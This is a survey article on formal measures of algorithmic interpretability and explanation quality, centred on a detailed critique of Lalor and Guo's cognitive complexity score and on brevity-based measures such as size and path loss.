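# Formal measures of algorithmic interpretability and explanation quality

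## What interpretability and explanation quality mean, and what measuring them involves

The interpretability of an algorithm is how well a given person can understand how it produces its outputs. An explanation is one particular account of the algorithm's behaviour, and its quality is how good that account is by some stated standard. Researchers, mostly in machine learning, have proposed formulas for both but disagree about what the formulas should measure.

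Much of this work concerns models, which are programs that turn an input, such as a loan application, into a prediction or decision. A computer usually fits the model to data by setting its weights, the stored numbers that determine what it computes. A neural network can have millions of weights or many more. Anyone with access can print them out, but a loan applicant could not learn from the printout why the bank turned them down.

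The difference between interpretability and explanation quality shows up even without machine learning. Take a bank that follows this rule:

*Approve if the applicant has a job AND (savings OR a guarantor).*

A guarantor is someone who promises to repay the loan if the borrower does not. Most adults can follow the rule at a first reading. Suppose an applicant has a job, savings and a guarantor, and the bank approves the loan. One loan officer explains the approval by citing the job and the savings, while another cites the job and the guarantor. Both are right, because either pair is enough under the rule. The rule is equally easy to understand in both cases, so judging which explanation is better requires a standard other than the rule.

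In *Measuring algorithmic interpretability*, Lalor and Guo (2022) call interpretability intrinsic when it means understanding the algorithm itself and post-hoc when it means understanding an output. They note that most existing methods are post-hoc.

### Why people want a number

A manager choosing between two algorithms can look up how accurate each one is and how long it takes to run, but no comparable measure exists for how hard the staff will find each one to understand. Lalor and Guo want to provide one. Without such a measure, researchers tend to declare a whole class of models interpretable and then look for the most accurate model within it. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) points out that this leaves open whether all models in the class are equally interpretable, and how to compare a model that uses few input features with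 one that uses few prototypes, meaning typical example cases.

Different explanation methods can give conflicting explanations of the same model on the same case, and developers have often defended their own method with a few examples that look good. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use explanation metrics that need no human subjects, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups. The field still has no consensus on which metrics to use.

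AI companies' interpretability teams have also moved towards work whose results they can check. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly and measuring progress by empirical feedback. Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, away from a full account of a network's mechanisms and towards catching misbehaviour in training and deployment. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Teams that plan to rely on other tools need to know how good those tools' results are.

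The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Lalor and Guo observe that it does not specify how much detail makes the information meaningful, or to whom it must be meaningful.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people ask for interpretability when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Postal sorting machines run without explanations because their mistakes matter little, and aircraft collision avoidance does so because engineers have studied and validated it thoroughly. People do want explanations from a loan model that is meant to be "fair", since no one has a full list of the ways in which it could be unfair. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, likewise traces the demand to a mismatch between what a model's training optimises and what matters in use. If they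 are right, researchers who write a formula for interpretability are formalising something people turn to when they cannot formalise their goals, so there is likely to be a gap between any formula and what its users hoped for. The attempt may still succeed, since researchers did formalise some notions of fairness and privacy, and Doshi-Velez and Kim credit those definitions with a blossoming of rigorous work.

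### Several aims under one word

Lipton's main complaint was that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and that the word covered several aims. Trust, the aim people mention most, is also unclear. If trust means only confidence that a model performs well, a good accuracy figure is enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means willingness to hand over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong and whether people would have got them right.

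Other users want hints about causes that scientists could test by experiment. Others want to know whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton gives the example of a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. These patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. Sometimes a doctor only wants useful information, such as a few similar past cases, and can get it without learning how the model works. And people subject to automated decisions want to know whether the decisions are fair and how to contest them.

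The properties that are supposed to make a model interpretable also vary. Lipton separates explanations produced after the fact from transparency, which can take three forms. The first is simulatability, or how well a person can predict a model's output by working through the model or its explanation. For Lipton, this means that a person can work through the whole computation in reasonable time. The second is that each part of the model has a meaning a person can grasp. The third is that the training procedure is well understood, so that one can prove, for example, that it always reaches a unique solution. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, do well on the third but do badly on simulatability when they have thousands of inputs. Lipton also notes that a long rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. So whether linear models are more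 interpretable than neural networks, as is often claimed, depends on the definition.

The vocabulary is still not settled. Zhong (2026) found in *GFGE* that some authors treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some reverse the order, and some use the two words interchangeably. Zhong defines interpretability relative to an observer, because what counts as a meaningful understanding depends on a person's task and background knowledge. This dependence seems hard to avoid, and it means that a model's interpretability score is incomplete without a description of the observer.

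### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that NLP researchers often confused the two, and described a case where the confusion would do harm. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and assumes the accompanying explanation gives the real basis for the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

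Neither asking users nor measuring how well they perform can establish whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. The system highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

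Jacovi and Goldberg advise keeping human judgement out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because a person who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This argument is persuasive for large networks but too strong for something like the loan rule, where anyone can check an explanation against the rule. That is one reason small examples are useful. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect no explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They prefer to ask how faithful it is, and for which models or inputs.

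A human reader may also reject an accurate explanation of a flawed model because the explanation looks odd. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that when an explanation of an image classifier highlights the background instead of the animal, the reader cannot tell whether the explanation method has failed or the classifier really does rely on the background.

The same problem arises when researchers try to describe the inside of a network. A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. Individual activations are hard to interpret because a network can mix many concepts in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an encoder turns the list of activations into a list several times as long, training pushes most entries of the longer list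 towards zero, and a decoder rebuilds the original activations from what remains. The method is attractive, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), because researchers can then study the features one at a time. But someone still has to describe in words what each feature represents, and that description may be plausible without being faithful.

A newer method generates the text of an explanation directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not explicitly reward faithfulness. The descriptions read as plausible, and the team's tests showed that they became more informative during training. The team checked its case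 studies with independent methods rather than relying on how plausible the descriptions seemed.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classified interpretability tests by how closely each matches real use. In an application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. For example, doctors diagnose patients using the system, or students use a homework-hint program and then take a test. The baseline is how much explanations written by people help. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence available, but it is slow and expensive.

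A human-grounded evaluation still uses human subjects but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. Experimenters may show participants pairs of explanations and ask which is better. They may show an input with an explanation and ask what the model's output will be, a test of simulatability. Or they may ask what would have to change for the output to be different. These tasks do not all measure the same thing. Jacovi and Goldberg's argument implies that a choice between two explanations measures plausibility.

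A functionally-grounded evaluation uses a proxy metric instead of experiments with people. A proxy metric is a quantity, such as the number of inputs a model uses, that is easy to measure and stands in for the one that matters. All 41 groups that Dembinsky and colleagues collected belong at this level. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such metrics most appropriate once someone had shown, in experiments with people, that the kind of model in question is easier to understand. They also accepted these metrics for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

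Lalor and Guo are less willing to wait for user studies, which they argue are expensive and tied to a particular task. A study may also show that people understand one algorithm better than another without showing why. A theory of how people learn could explain the difference, if the theory is right.

### Measuring what nobody can observe

Social scientists have long measured things they cannot see, such as intelligence or social standing, and Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought their vocabulary into computer science in *Measurement and Fairness*. The unobservable quality is called a construct. To measure it, a researcher picks something observable, such as income, and assumes a relationship between the two. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score was 6 out of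 100 one year and 96 the next, a difference more likely due to an unreliable score than to a change in the teacher's effectiveness.

A measurement is valid to the extent that it captures the intended construct. Some American health programmes used the cost of patients' past care as a proxy to find those with the greatest care needs. Sicker patients tend to cost more, but patients with poor access to care cost less, however ill they are. In one model that used this proxy, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black, despite the racial disparities in American health.

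Jacobs and Wallach break validity into several questions, most of which also apply to interpretability. For example, depth could measure how interpretable a decision tree is. A decision tree makes predictions through chains of yes-or-no questions, and its depth is the length of the longest chain. One validity question is whether the measure looks sensible, and depth does. Another is whether it leaves out something important, such as whether the reader knows the terms in the questions. A third is whether it agrees with other measures of understanding, which helps only if somebody has validated those measures. Jacobs and Wallach warn that scores which predict reoffending from arrest records would probably agree with one another, and would all miss crimes that never led to an arrest.

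Lalor and Guo also distinguish between reflective and formative measures. A reflective measure changes because the hidden quality has changed. For example, people take longer to work out a model's output when a confusing model replaces a simple one. With a formative measure, the researcher assumes that the measure determines the quality. On this view, making a tree deeper makes it less interpretable. Measuring response time requires human participants, and the result also depends on other things, such as how fast they read. Tree depth can be calculated without participants, but it shows a designer what to change only if depth determines understanding, and no calculation on the tree can establish that.

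Even a valid measure can stop working once people aim at it. This is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In credit rating, for example, Lipton notes that borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit while spending as before, which makes them no better able to repay. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed,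 and that the danger is greater when very large gaps are not especially rare.

The rival proposals differ first over what to measure. Lalor and Guo compute a cognitive complexity score from an algorithm's structure and what a group of readers already knows. Other researchers equate interpretability with brevity, and measure the size of the model, the difficulty of answering questions about it, or the length of the proofs that it behaves as intended. Some measure how well a model fits a particular user. Others measure how accurately an explanation describes the model, regardless of how readers understand it. Still others think no single measure is enough, as Lipton's list of aims might suggest.

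## Reading interpretability off an algorithm's code: the cognitive complexity score

In the 1960s computer scientists began to compare algorithms by the number of steps a computer needs to run them. These comparisons ignore many differences between real computers, but programmers still find them useful. Lalor and Guo designed their cognitive complexity score as a similar measure for people.

Interpretability depends on the reader, and the main advantage of the cognitive complexity score is that it accounts for this. *A Cognitive Load Theory Approach to Defining and Measuring Task Complexity* (Chen, Paas and Sweller, 2023) cites a review that found 24 definitions of task complexity, only two of which refer to a person's prior knowledge.

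The score can also help with teaching. It is a sum over the algorithm's operations, so a teacher can see which operation adds most to the total and what a student would need to learn to reduce it. Lalor and Guo also wrote down their assumptions precisely enough that anyone can check them by hand.

### Counting what a reader has to hold in mind

The psychology comes from cognitive load theory, a theory of teaching based on the limits of memory. Working memory, which people use for conscious thought, can deal with only a few new items at once. Long-term memory has no practical limit. It stores knowledge as schemas, each of which a person handles as a single unit, however much it contains. A fluent reader sees the word "dog" as one item, while someone just learning the alphabet sees three letters.

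Load depends on how many elements a person must consider together. The chemical symbols are hard to memorise because there are so many, but a student can learn them one at a time, so the load at any moment is low. In algebra, by contrast, Chen and colleagues count 28 interacting elements for a novice learning to solve a/b = c for a, including the symbols, the steps and the reasons for them. They count only one for an expert who remembers the whole solution.

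They acknowledge that these counts are rough, because researchers can only estimate what is in someone's long-term memory, from tests or a teacher's judgement. Small differences in load are therefore unlikely to show up in the results, so most experiments in this tradition compare tasks with very large differences.

Lalor and Guo take three things from the theory: the number of elements, how they interact, and what the learner already knows. They leave out the extra load that comes from bad teaching or a confusing layout, so the score describes the algorithm itself rather than any particular presentation of it.

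### From code to a graph

The calculation starts from a control flow graph, a diagram of a program's blocks of instructions and the paths between them. Programs can jump around in complicated ways, so Lalor and Guo rely on the structured program theorem, which Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini published in 1966. According to the theorem, three arrangements are enough to build any algorithm:

- sequence, where one block follows another
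- selection, where a condition decides which block comes next
- iteration, where a block repeats for as long as a condition holds.

This gives Lalor and Guo a standard set of parts for every algorithm, from taking an average to running a neural network. But rewriting a program in this form can change what a reader has to follow. In *The Böhm–Jacopini Theorem Is False, Propositionally*, Kozen and Tseng (2008) point out that the construction adds auxiliary variables, which researchers in the 1970s showed are unavoidable with these three arrangements alone. An auxiliary variable might record whether a loop should stop early. One well-known version turns the entire program into a single loop with a counter for the next instruction, so the original layout disappears. The theorem therefore guarantees that a graph of the right kind exists, but the graph may look nothing like how people think about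 the algorithm.

Scoring programs by their graphs is an old idea. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, proposed the cyclomatic complexity of a program:

*v = e − n + 2p*

Here e is the number of arrows in the graph, n is the number of blocks and p is the number of separate pieces, which is 1 for a single program. An if-then-else has four arrows and four blocks, so v = 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. For a program built from the three standard arrangements, v is also the number of conditions plus one. The loan rule has three conditions (a job, savings, a guarantor), so its cyclomatic complexity is 4.

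McCabe wanted to know how hard a program would be to test and maintain. At the time some companies limited the length of programs, and he objected that a 50-line program with 25 if-statements in a row can have about 33.5 million paths. He advised programmers to keep the complexity of each module at 10 or below, a limit he called reasonable "but not magical". He scored 24 subroutines that the staff of a graphics project had chosen as troublesome, and the ranking by complexity closely matched the staff's ranking by reliability.

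His measure does not change when a programmer adds statements that don't branch, so ten lines of arithmetic and a thousand both have a complexity of 1. That makes sense for counting the paths to test, but much less for understanding the arithmetic. The number is also the same for every reader. (Later experiments tested whether code metrics predict understanding at all.) Lalor and Guo keep the graph, but they also count the operations and adjust the graph to the reader.

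### Putting in what the reader knows

Lalor and Guo define a user group as a set of people who have the same schemas. Their procedure starts by breaking the algorithm down into a graph of its most basic operations. It then replaces each part of the graph that matches one of the group's schemas with a single operation. For example, taking an average is one operation for a group that knows what an average is, but an addition followed by a division for a group that doesn't. The replacements continue until the group knows every operation in the graph and no larger schema fits.

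When a condition limits an operation to some cases, the reader has to remember which ones. Lalor and Guo call this a context and draw it as a frame around the operations it covers. A loop over a complete list adds no context, because people understand "all the items" without going through a loop in their heads. Adding a thousand items to the list gives a computer more work but doesn't make the procedure harder to understand.

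The result is an operation context graph. Each operation in it has a load:

*load = contexts + parents + 1*

The parents are the operations whose results feed into this one, and the 1 is for the operation itself. The cognitive complexity score (CC) is the sum, over all the operations, of e raised to the power of the load, where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718:

*CC = sum over operations of e^(contexts + parents + 1)*

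A higher score means that the algorithm is harder for the group to understand.

Lalor and Guo illustrate this with a revenue calculation. A shop has a list of items with prices and quantities sold, and wants the total revenue. A novice sees two operations. The multiplication of price by quantity has no parents and no context, so it scores e. The addition depends on the multiplication, so it scores e². An expert knows the dot product, which multiplies two lists item by item and adds up the results, and sees a single operation that scores e.

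Now suppose the shop wants only the revenue from items that cost more than $10. This condition applies to every operation, so each load rises by one. If the shop must also have sold more than 100 of the item, each load rises by one again.

| Revenue from | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| All items | e + e² ≈ 10.1 | e ≈ 2.7 |
| Items over $10 | e² + e³ ≈ 27.5 | e² ≈ 7.4 |
| Items over $10 with more than 100 sold | e³ + e⁴ ≈ 74.7 | e³ ≈ 20.1 |

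Each condition multiplies the score by about 2.7 for both groups. Learning the dot product divides it by about 3.7, so the expert's score with two conditions is lower than the novice's with one.

### Why the exponential matters

Lalor and Guo use an exponential because load is supposed to rise faster than the number of interacting elements. They accept that other functions might work and do not derive the base e from data. The exponential makes the score very sensitive to counting errors, since counting one element too many in an operation multiplies that operation's contribution by about 2.7. This is a problem if the counts are as rough as Chen and colleagues believe.

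It is also unclear what counts as an element. For someone who knows multiplication, solving a/b = c for a could be one operation with a score of 2.7. If all 28 of the novice's elements went into a single operation, the score would be e²⁸, or about 1.4 trillion. Cognitive load theory has no fixed unit for counting elements, so two careful analysts could reach very different scores.

*How many variables can humans process?* (2005) reports an experiment on how many variables people can handle at once. Participants interpreted statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the values of others and the problem is hard to split into parts. According to the University of Queensland (2005), the participants were 30 academics, who completed written descriptions to match a set of bar graphs. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three-way and four-way interactions, and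 participants did no better than chance on five-way interactions.

A sum of exponentials fits poorly with a sharp limit of this kind. A single operation with a load of 5 scores about 148, and so do 55 unconnected operations with a load of 1. Most people could get through 55 simple steps, but might never manage one step that requires considering five things together. A score that becomes enormous beyond four or five elements might be more realistic. The comparison is rough, though, because someone studying an algorithm can usually write down intermediate results, and the variables in a statistical interaction are not quite the same as parents and contexts.

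### Two recommender systems

Lalor and Guo tried the score on two algorithms that predict how a person will rate a film. The user-item bias algorithm starts from the average of all ratings, then adds one correction for whether people tend to rate the film above or below average and another for whether the user is a generous or harsh rater. The nearest neighbours algorithm finds the users whose past ratings are most like this user's and averages their ratings of the film, giving more weight to the closest matches.

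Lalor and Guo used exam syllabuses to define the two groups. Novices know the mathematics in an American high school equivalency exam, and experts know the mathematics in a test for graduate school. Only the graduate school test includes vector and matrix multiplication.

The user-item bias algorithm has six operations. One way to assign their loads gives exactly the published total:

- The overall average has no parents or contexts and scores e.
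- The film's correction needs a subtraction and an average, each with one parent and one context (the ratings of that film), so each scores e³.
- The user's correction needs a subtraction with two parents and one context, which scores e⁴, and an average that scores e³.
- The final addition has three parents and scores e⁴.

The sum is 2e⁴ + 3e³ + e, or 172.17. None of these operations involves vectors, so the score is the same for novices and experts. Nearest neighbours, however, has 17 operations for novices and 12 for experts.

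| | User-item bias | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Score for novices | 172.17 | 359.69 |
| Score for experts | 172.17 | 259.27 |
| Computing steps | 2,700 | 1,705,492 |
| Prediction error (lower is better) | 0.872 | 0.791 |
| Ranking quality (higher is better) | 0.073 | 0.093 |

The error and ranking figures come from a standard set of 100,000 film ratings. Lalor and Guo regard the two algorithms' predictions as similar in quality, and suggest that managers may prefer user-item bias because it is easier to interpret. But nearest neighbours has about 9% lower error and about 27% higher ranking quality. A manager would need to know what a difference of 87 points for experts, or 188 for novices, means in practice, and the paper doesn't relate the points to any practical measure, such as training time.

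Lalor and Guo ran no human study to validate the score. They checked that it matches the common opinion that user-item bias is the more interpretable algorithm. This is weak support because much simpler measures match that opinion too. Counting operations gives 6, 12 and 17, which puts the algorithms in the same order. Any measure that rises with load would do the same, so the example cannot show whether the exponential is right. A better test would take two algorithms that the score and a plain operation count rank differently, and measure which one people learn faster.

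### Four claimed properties

Lalor and Guo claim that the score has four mathematical properties, and give a short proof of each.

Universality means that the score exists for every algorithm and every user group. The proof uses the structured program theorem. A group with no relevant schemas sees the algorithm in its most basic form, taken in the proof to be machine code. Each relevant schema makes the graph smaller, and a group that knows the whole algorithm sees a single operation.

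Computability means that a machine can calculate the score. Once someone has specified the algorithm and the schemas, the machine has to find copies of small graphs inside a larger one. This can be slow, but good software exists for it. The search matches the shape of the code and cannot in general match what the code does, because, as *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes, no program can always tell whether two other programs compute the same function. If a programmer computes an average in an unusual way, the search may not recognise it.

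Uniqueness means that each pairing of an algorithm and a group has exactly one score. The proof assumes that people use the highest-level schemas they have, which rules out using a smaller schema in place of a larger one that contains it. But two schemas can overlap without either containing the other. Suppose a program rescales a new rating, averages the old ratings, subtracts the average from the new rating and squares the result. A reader might have one schema for "difference from the average" and another for "squared difference". Both include the subtraction, so the reader can use only one of them. The first gives a score of e + 2e² ≈ 17.5 and the second gives 2e + e³ ≈ 25.5. The proof does not cover this case, and the score is not unique unless the framework has an extra rule for choosing between overlapping schemas.

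Monotonicity means that more expertise never raises the score. If one group has all of another group's schemas and some extra ones, the score for the first group should be the same or lower. Lalor and Guo argue that the score falls because new schemas can only merge operations, which leaves fewer of them.

### Checking monotonicity

The following check extends the revenue example and does not come from their paper. The price of a product consists of a base price and a delivery charge, and the quantity sold consists of online sales and shop sales. The program works out each of these four figures in a separate operation. It then adds the two parts of the price, adds the two parts of the quantity, and multiplies the totals.

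For a novice, the four starting operations have no parents and score e each. The two additions and the multiplication have two parents each, so each has a load of 3 and scores e³. The total is 4e + 3e³ ≈ 71.1.

An expert has seen this pattern so often that they have one schema for the last three operations. All four figures now feed directly into the merged operation, so it has four parents and a load of 5. The total is 4e + e⁵ ≈ 159.3.

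So the expert's score is more than twice the novice's, and the claim of monotonicity fails. The expert has fewer operations, five instead of seven, as the proof requires. But the proof does not account for the fact that a merged operation takes on the parents of everything inside it, and the exponential can then raise the score by more than the merging lowers it. This does not happen with the dot product in the original revenue example because the dot product has no parents. The expert also cannot avoid the higher score by going back to the three separate operations, because the uniqueness proof relies on everyone using the largest schema available.

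People are unlikely to behave like this, because an expert who knows the pattern also knows how to add and multiply, and can think of the calculation in whichever way is easier. The fault is in the rules for building the graph, so it may be fixable.

### Scoring a neural network

Lalor and Guo believe their framework can show the size of the interpretability gap between deep neural networks and simpler algorithms. They do not score a network in the paper, but a rough calculation is easy. Each layer of a simple network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, adds another set of stored numbers, sets negative results to zero, and passes the output to the next layer.

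For an expert who knows matrix multiplication, each layer has three operations. The multiplication scores e, and the addition and the clipping score e² each. Going through all the layers is a pass over a complete list, which adds nothing to the score, so the total is e + 2e² ≈ 17.5 however many layers the network has.

This seems far too low, and a defender might reply that the loop over layers and the loop over inputs should count as contexts. Two contexts multiply the score by e², which raises it to about 129, still below the simple film recommender's 172. If the matrix multiplication also counts the previous layer's output as a parent, the score becomes about 164. For a novice who has to split the matrix multiplication into multiplying and adding, the score is about 25 without the contexts and 184 with them. All of these versions rate a network with a billion weights as about as interpretable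 as user-item bias, or more so.

The other option is to unroll the network, so that every weight has its own operation in the graph. Each multiplication then scores e, and adding its result to a running total scores e³, so each weight contributes about 23 points. A million weights give about 23 million points. The network now scores far above the recommender, but its score mostly reflects the number of weights, which can be counted directly.

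The score for the same network depends on how the analyst draws the additions. Suppose one unit in the network adds up a thousand products. The sum scores about 20,000 points if it is drawn as a chain of 999 additions with two parents each, but e¹⁰⁰¹ points, a number with 435 digits, if it is drawn as one addition with a thousand parents.

### What counts as the algorithm

These results raise the question of what "the algorithm" is when a model has learned from data. It could be the training procedure that sets the weights, the general code that runs any network of that design, or the particular function that results from one set of weights. The general code is short and quite easy to learn, so the low scores are reasonable for it. But two banks could run the same code with different weights, and only one might get fair results. An applicant who asks why a bank turned them down is asking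 about the function that results from that bank's weights.

The same ambiguity affects simple programs. If a programmer writes out the loan rule in code, with approval as one operation under three conditions, the score is e⁴ ≈ 54.6. The programmer could instead store the decision for each of the eight possible combinations of answers in a table and write a program that looks up the applicant's row. The code now has one operation and scores e ≈ 2.7, though every applicant gets the same decision. Lalor and Guo suggest that regulators could set a maximum score for loan algorithms, but regulators would then have to specify whether the table counts toward the score.

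Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that there is no precise test for whether two programs express the same algorithm. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two given numbers. One version divides and keeps the remainder, while the other subtracts repeatedly until it reaches the same point. They consider it debatable whether these are one algorithm or two. They also describe pairs of clearly different algorithms connected by a series of small changes, where it is hard to say which change produced a new algorithm.

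Another of their examples compares two programs that do the same job. The first is a decision tree that contains 63 yes-or-no questions but uses only six of them on any run. The second has a separate case for every combination of the 63 answers, about nine billion billion in all. Blass and colleagues argue that the two programs define the same algorithm, provided the description leaves out how the programs look up the answers, though they admit that people would be hard to convince. Any count of conditions would give the two programs very different scores.

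*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats whether two programs are essentially the same as a subjective decision, and different choices lead to different sets of algorithms. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its main title with Blass and colleagues' earlier paper, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance based on chains of changes that preserve what a program does. With such a distance, one could reasonably require that programs close to each other have similar interpretability scores. Lalor and Guo don't prove that their score meets such a requirement. Their uniqueness result applies to an algorithm already written in a particular form, so two firms could use the same method, write it differently, and get different scores.

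### What a defender could change

Lalor and Guo allow slower-growing cost functions, but monotonicity still fails, for a large enough schema, with any cost that grows faster than in proportion to the load. Suppose the cost of an operation is the square of its load. In the revenue check, the three separate operations then cost 27 and the merged one costs 25, so the expert has the lower cost. But with six starting figures and five operations to combine them, the separate operations cost 45 and the merged one costs 49.

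A penalty proportional to the load does work. The score is then the number of operations, plus the number of arrows between them, plus one for each context an operation sits in, and merging operations cannot increase any of these. However, a proportional penalty abandons the idea that interacting elements are especially hard to handle, which was the reason for using cognitive load theory. The experiment on statistical interactions suggests that the penalty should, if anything, grow faster than exponentially.

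A better repair is to make schemas optional. The score would be the lowest that a group can get from any combination of the schemas it has. An expert can always fall back on the novice's version, so extra knowledge can never raise the score, whatever the cost function. In the revenue check, the expert would get 71.1, the same as the novice. The score would also be unique again, since there is only one lowest score even if several graphs reach it. However, the computer would have to search longer, and the repair assumes that people switch to an easier view when one is available. Cognitive load theory holds that people usually rely on their highest-level schemas, and only experiments can settle whether they switch.

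Optional schemas do not help with neural networks, where the difficulty is deciding what to put in the graph. *A Parametric Model of Cognitive Complexity for Symbolic Knowledge-Based Decision Systems* (Sabbatini, 2026) takes a more modest approach and scores only models that consist of explicit rules. It represents the reader by a few adjustable numbers instead of a list of schemas.

Each rule has a structural cost C and a branching factor B, which is the number of ways to satisfy the rule. A simple condition such as "has a job" has C = 2, one point for the variable and one for the value. Joining conditions with AND adds their C values. Joining simple conditions with OR averages their C values but increases B. In the loan rule, "savings OR a guarantor" has C = 2 and B = 2. Adding the job requirement gives the whole rule C = 4 and B = 2, for a product of 8. A stricter rule requiring all three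 conditions would have C = 6 and B = 1, for a product of 6. On this model, the loan rule is harder than the stricter one because there are two ways to qualify. If every condition becomes a context, Lalor and Guo's formula gives 54.6 for both rules.

Exponents on C and B adjust the score for the reader. An exponent above 1 means that the reader finds that kind of complexity harder than average, and one below 1 means easier. Sabbatini describes a "domain user" with 1.3 for both and a "domain expert" with 0.7 for both. The loan rule scores about 14.9 for the user and 4.3 for the expert. The score for a set of rules is the average score per rule multiplied by the number of rules, and by a further factor if the reader has to take the rules in order. The number of rules and the further factor also have exponents for the reader.

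Sabbatini applied the model to six sets of rules for identifying iris flowers from the size of their petals. Five of the sets are logically equivalent, yet their total complexity scores for a neutral reader range from 16 to 36. When Sabbatini scored the sets for five reader profiles, a different set was easiest for each. But Sabbatini invented the profiles and their exponents, and the rankings changed because the formula used different exponents for each profile. The experiment had no human participants, so whether real readers differ in this way remains untested.

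## Interpretability as brevity: small models, easy questions and short proofs

Lalor and Guo can score an algorithm only after someone has listed what the reader knows. Many researchers avoid this step by measuring brevity instead. They count a model as interpretable if it has few parts, if a computer can quickly answer questions about it, or if a short description or proof accounts for its behaviour. These measures don't include a reader, but a description is short only in a particular language, so the score still depends on who chose the language and whether the reader knows it.

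### Counting the parts

The simplest measure is size. For a linear model, researchers usually count the inputs with nonzero weights, and call a model with few of them sparse. For a decision tree they count the questions, and for a set of rules they add up the conditions. These counts can depend on the notation. The loan rule has three conditions, but in a notation that allows only AND within a rule, it becomes two rules, "job AND savings" and "job AND guarantor", with four conditions in total.

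Size can also be one term in a larger score. For algorithms that learn rules from data, one such score is a weighted sum:

*interpretability = a × predictivity + b × stability + c × simplicity*

Predictivity is a measure of accuracy, and simplicity depends on the total length of the rules. Stability measures whether the algorithm finds the same rules in two independent samples of data. If it finds n₁ rules in one sample and n₂ in the other, and s rules appear in both, then

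*stability = 2s / (n₁ + n₂)*

Suppose a bank runs such an algorithm on two sets of past loans. It finds "job AND savings" and "job AND guarantor" in the first set, but "job AND savings" and "job AND high income" in the second. The stability is 2 × 1 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. Staff who had learned the first pair of rules would have to learn a new rule, so it is reasonable to count this instability against the algorithm. Predictivity is harder to justify, because an algorithm can raise its score by becoming more accurate even if its rules are no easier to understand. The user also chooses the weights a, b and c.

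In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why size is such a common measure of interpretability. They suggest that people take in a model piece by piece, reading a linear model one weight at a time and a tree one question at a time. An interpretable step is a small change of this kind, and a path is a series of steps from a trivial model to the finished one. The shortest path has one step for each non-zero weight in a linear model and one for each question in a tree, so the usual measures of size are special cases of path length.

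Two models of the same size can still differ in how much sense the intermediate versions make. To capture this, Bersimas and colleagues add up the errors along the path:

*loss of a path = γc₁ + γ²c₂ + γ³c₃ + …*

Here c₁ is the error of the model after one step, c₂ the error after two, and so on, and γ is a positive number that the user picks. A lower loss means a more interpretable path, and a model's loss is the loss of its best path.

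For the loan rule, let γ = 1 and let the error be the number of wrong decisions over the eight possible combinations of answers. A tree that starts with the job question makes one mistake after that question, one after the savings question and none after the guarantor question, so its loss is 2. A tree that starts with the savings question needs four questions and makes 3, 1, 1 and 0 mistakes after them, so its loss is 5. Once complete, both trees always make the same decisions as the bank.

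The choice of γ can reverse a ranking. Bertsimas and colleagues predict children's ages from standardised height and weight, and the best formula is 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight. Reading the height term first gives an error of 1.13, which falls to 0.25 once the weight term is added. Reading the weight term first gives an initial error of 4.74, because that term alone implies that heavier children are younger. A different path starts with the most accurate height-only model, which has an error of 0.42, but changing one coefficient can then reduce the error only to 0.39. This path has a lower loss than the height-first path to the best formula when γ = 1 (0.81 against 1.38), but a higher loss when γ = 10 (43.2 against 36.3). Bertsimas and colleagues prove that a very large γ brings the measure back to counting steps, while a very small γ favours models that are as accurate as possible at each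 step in turn.

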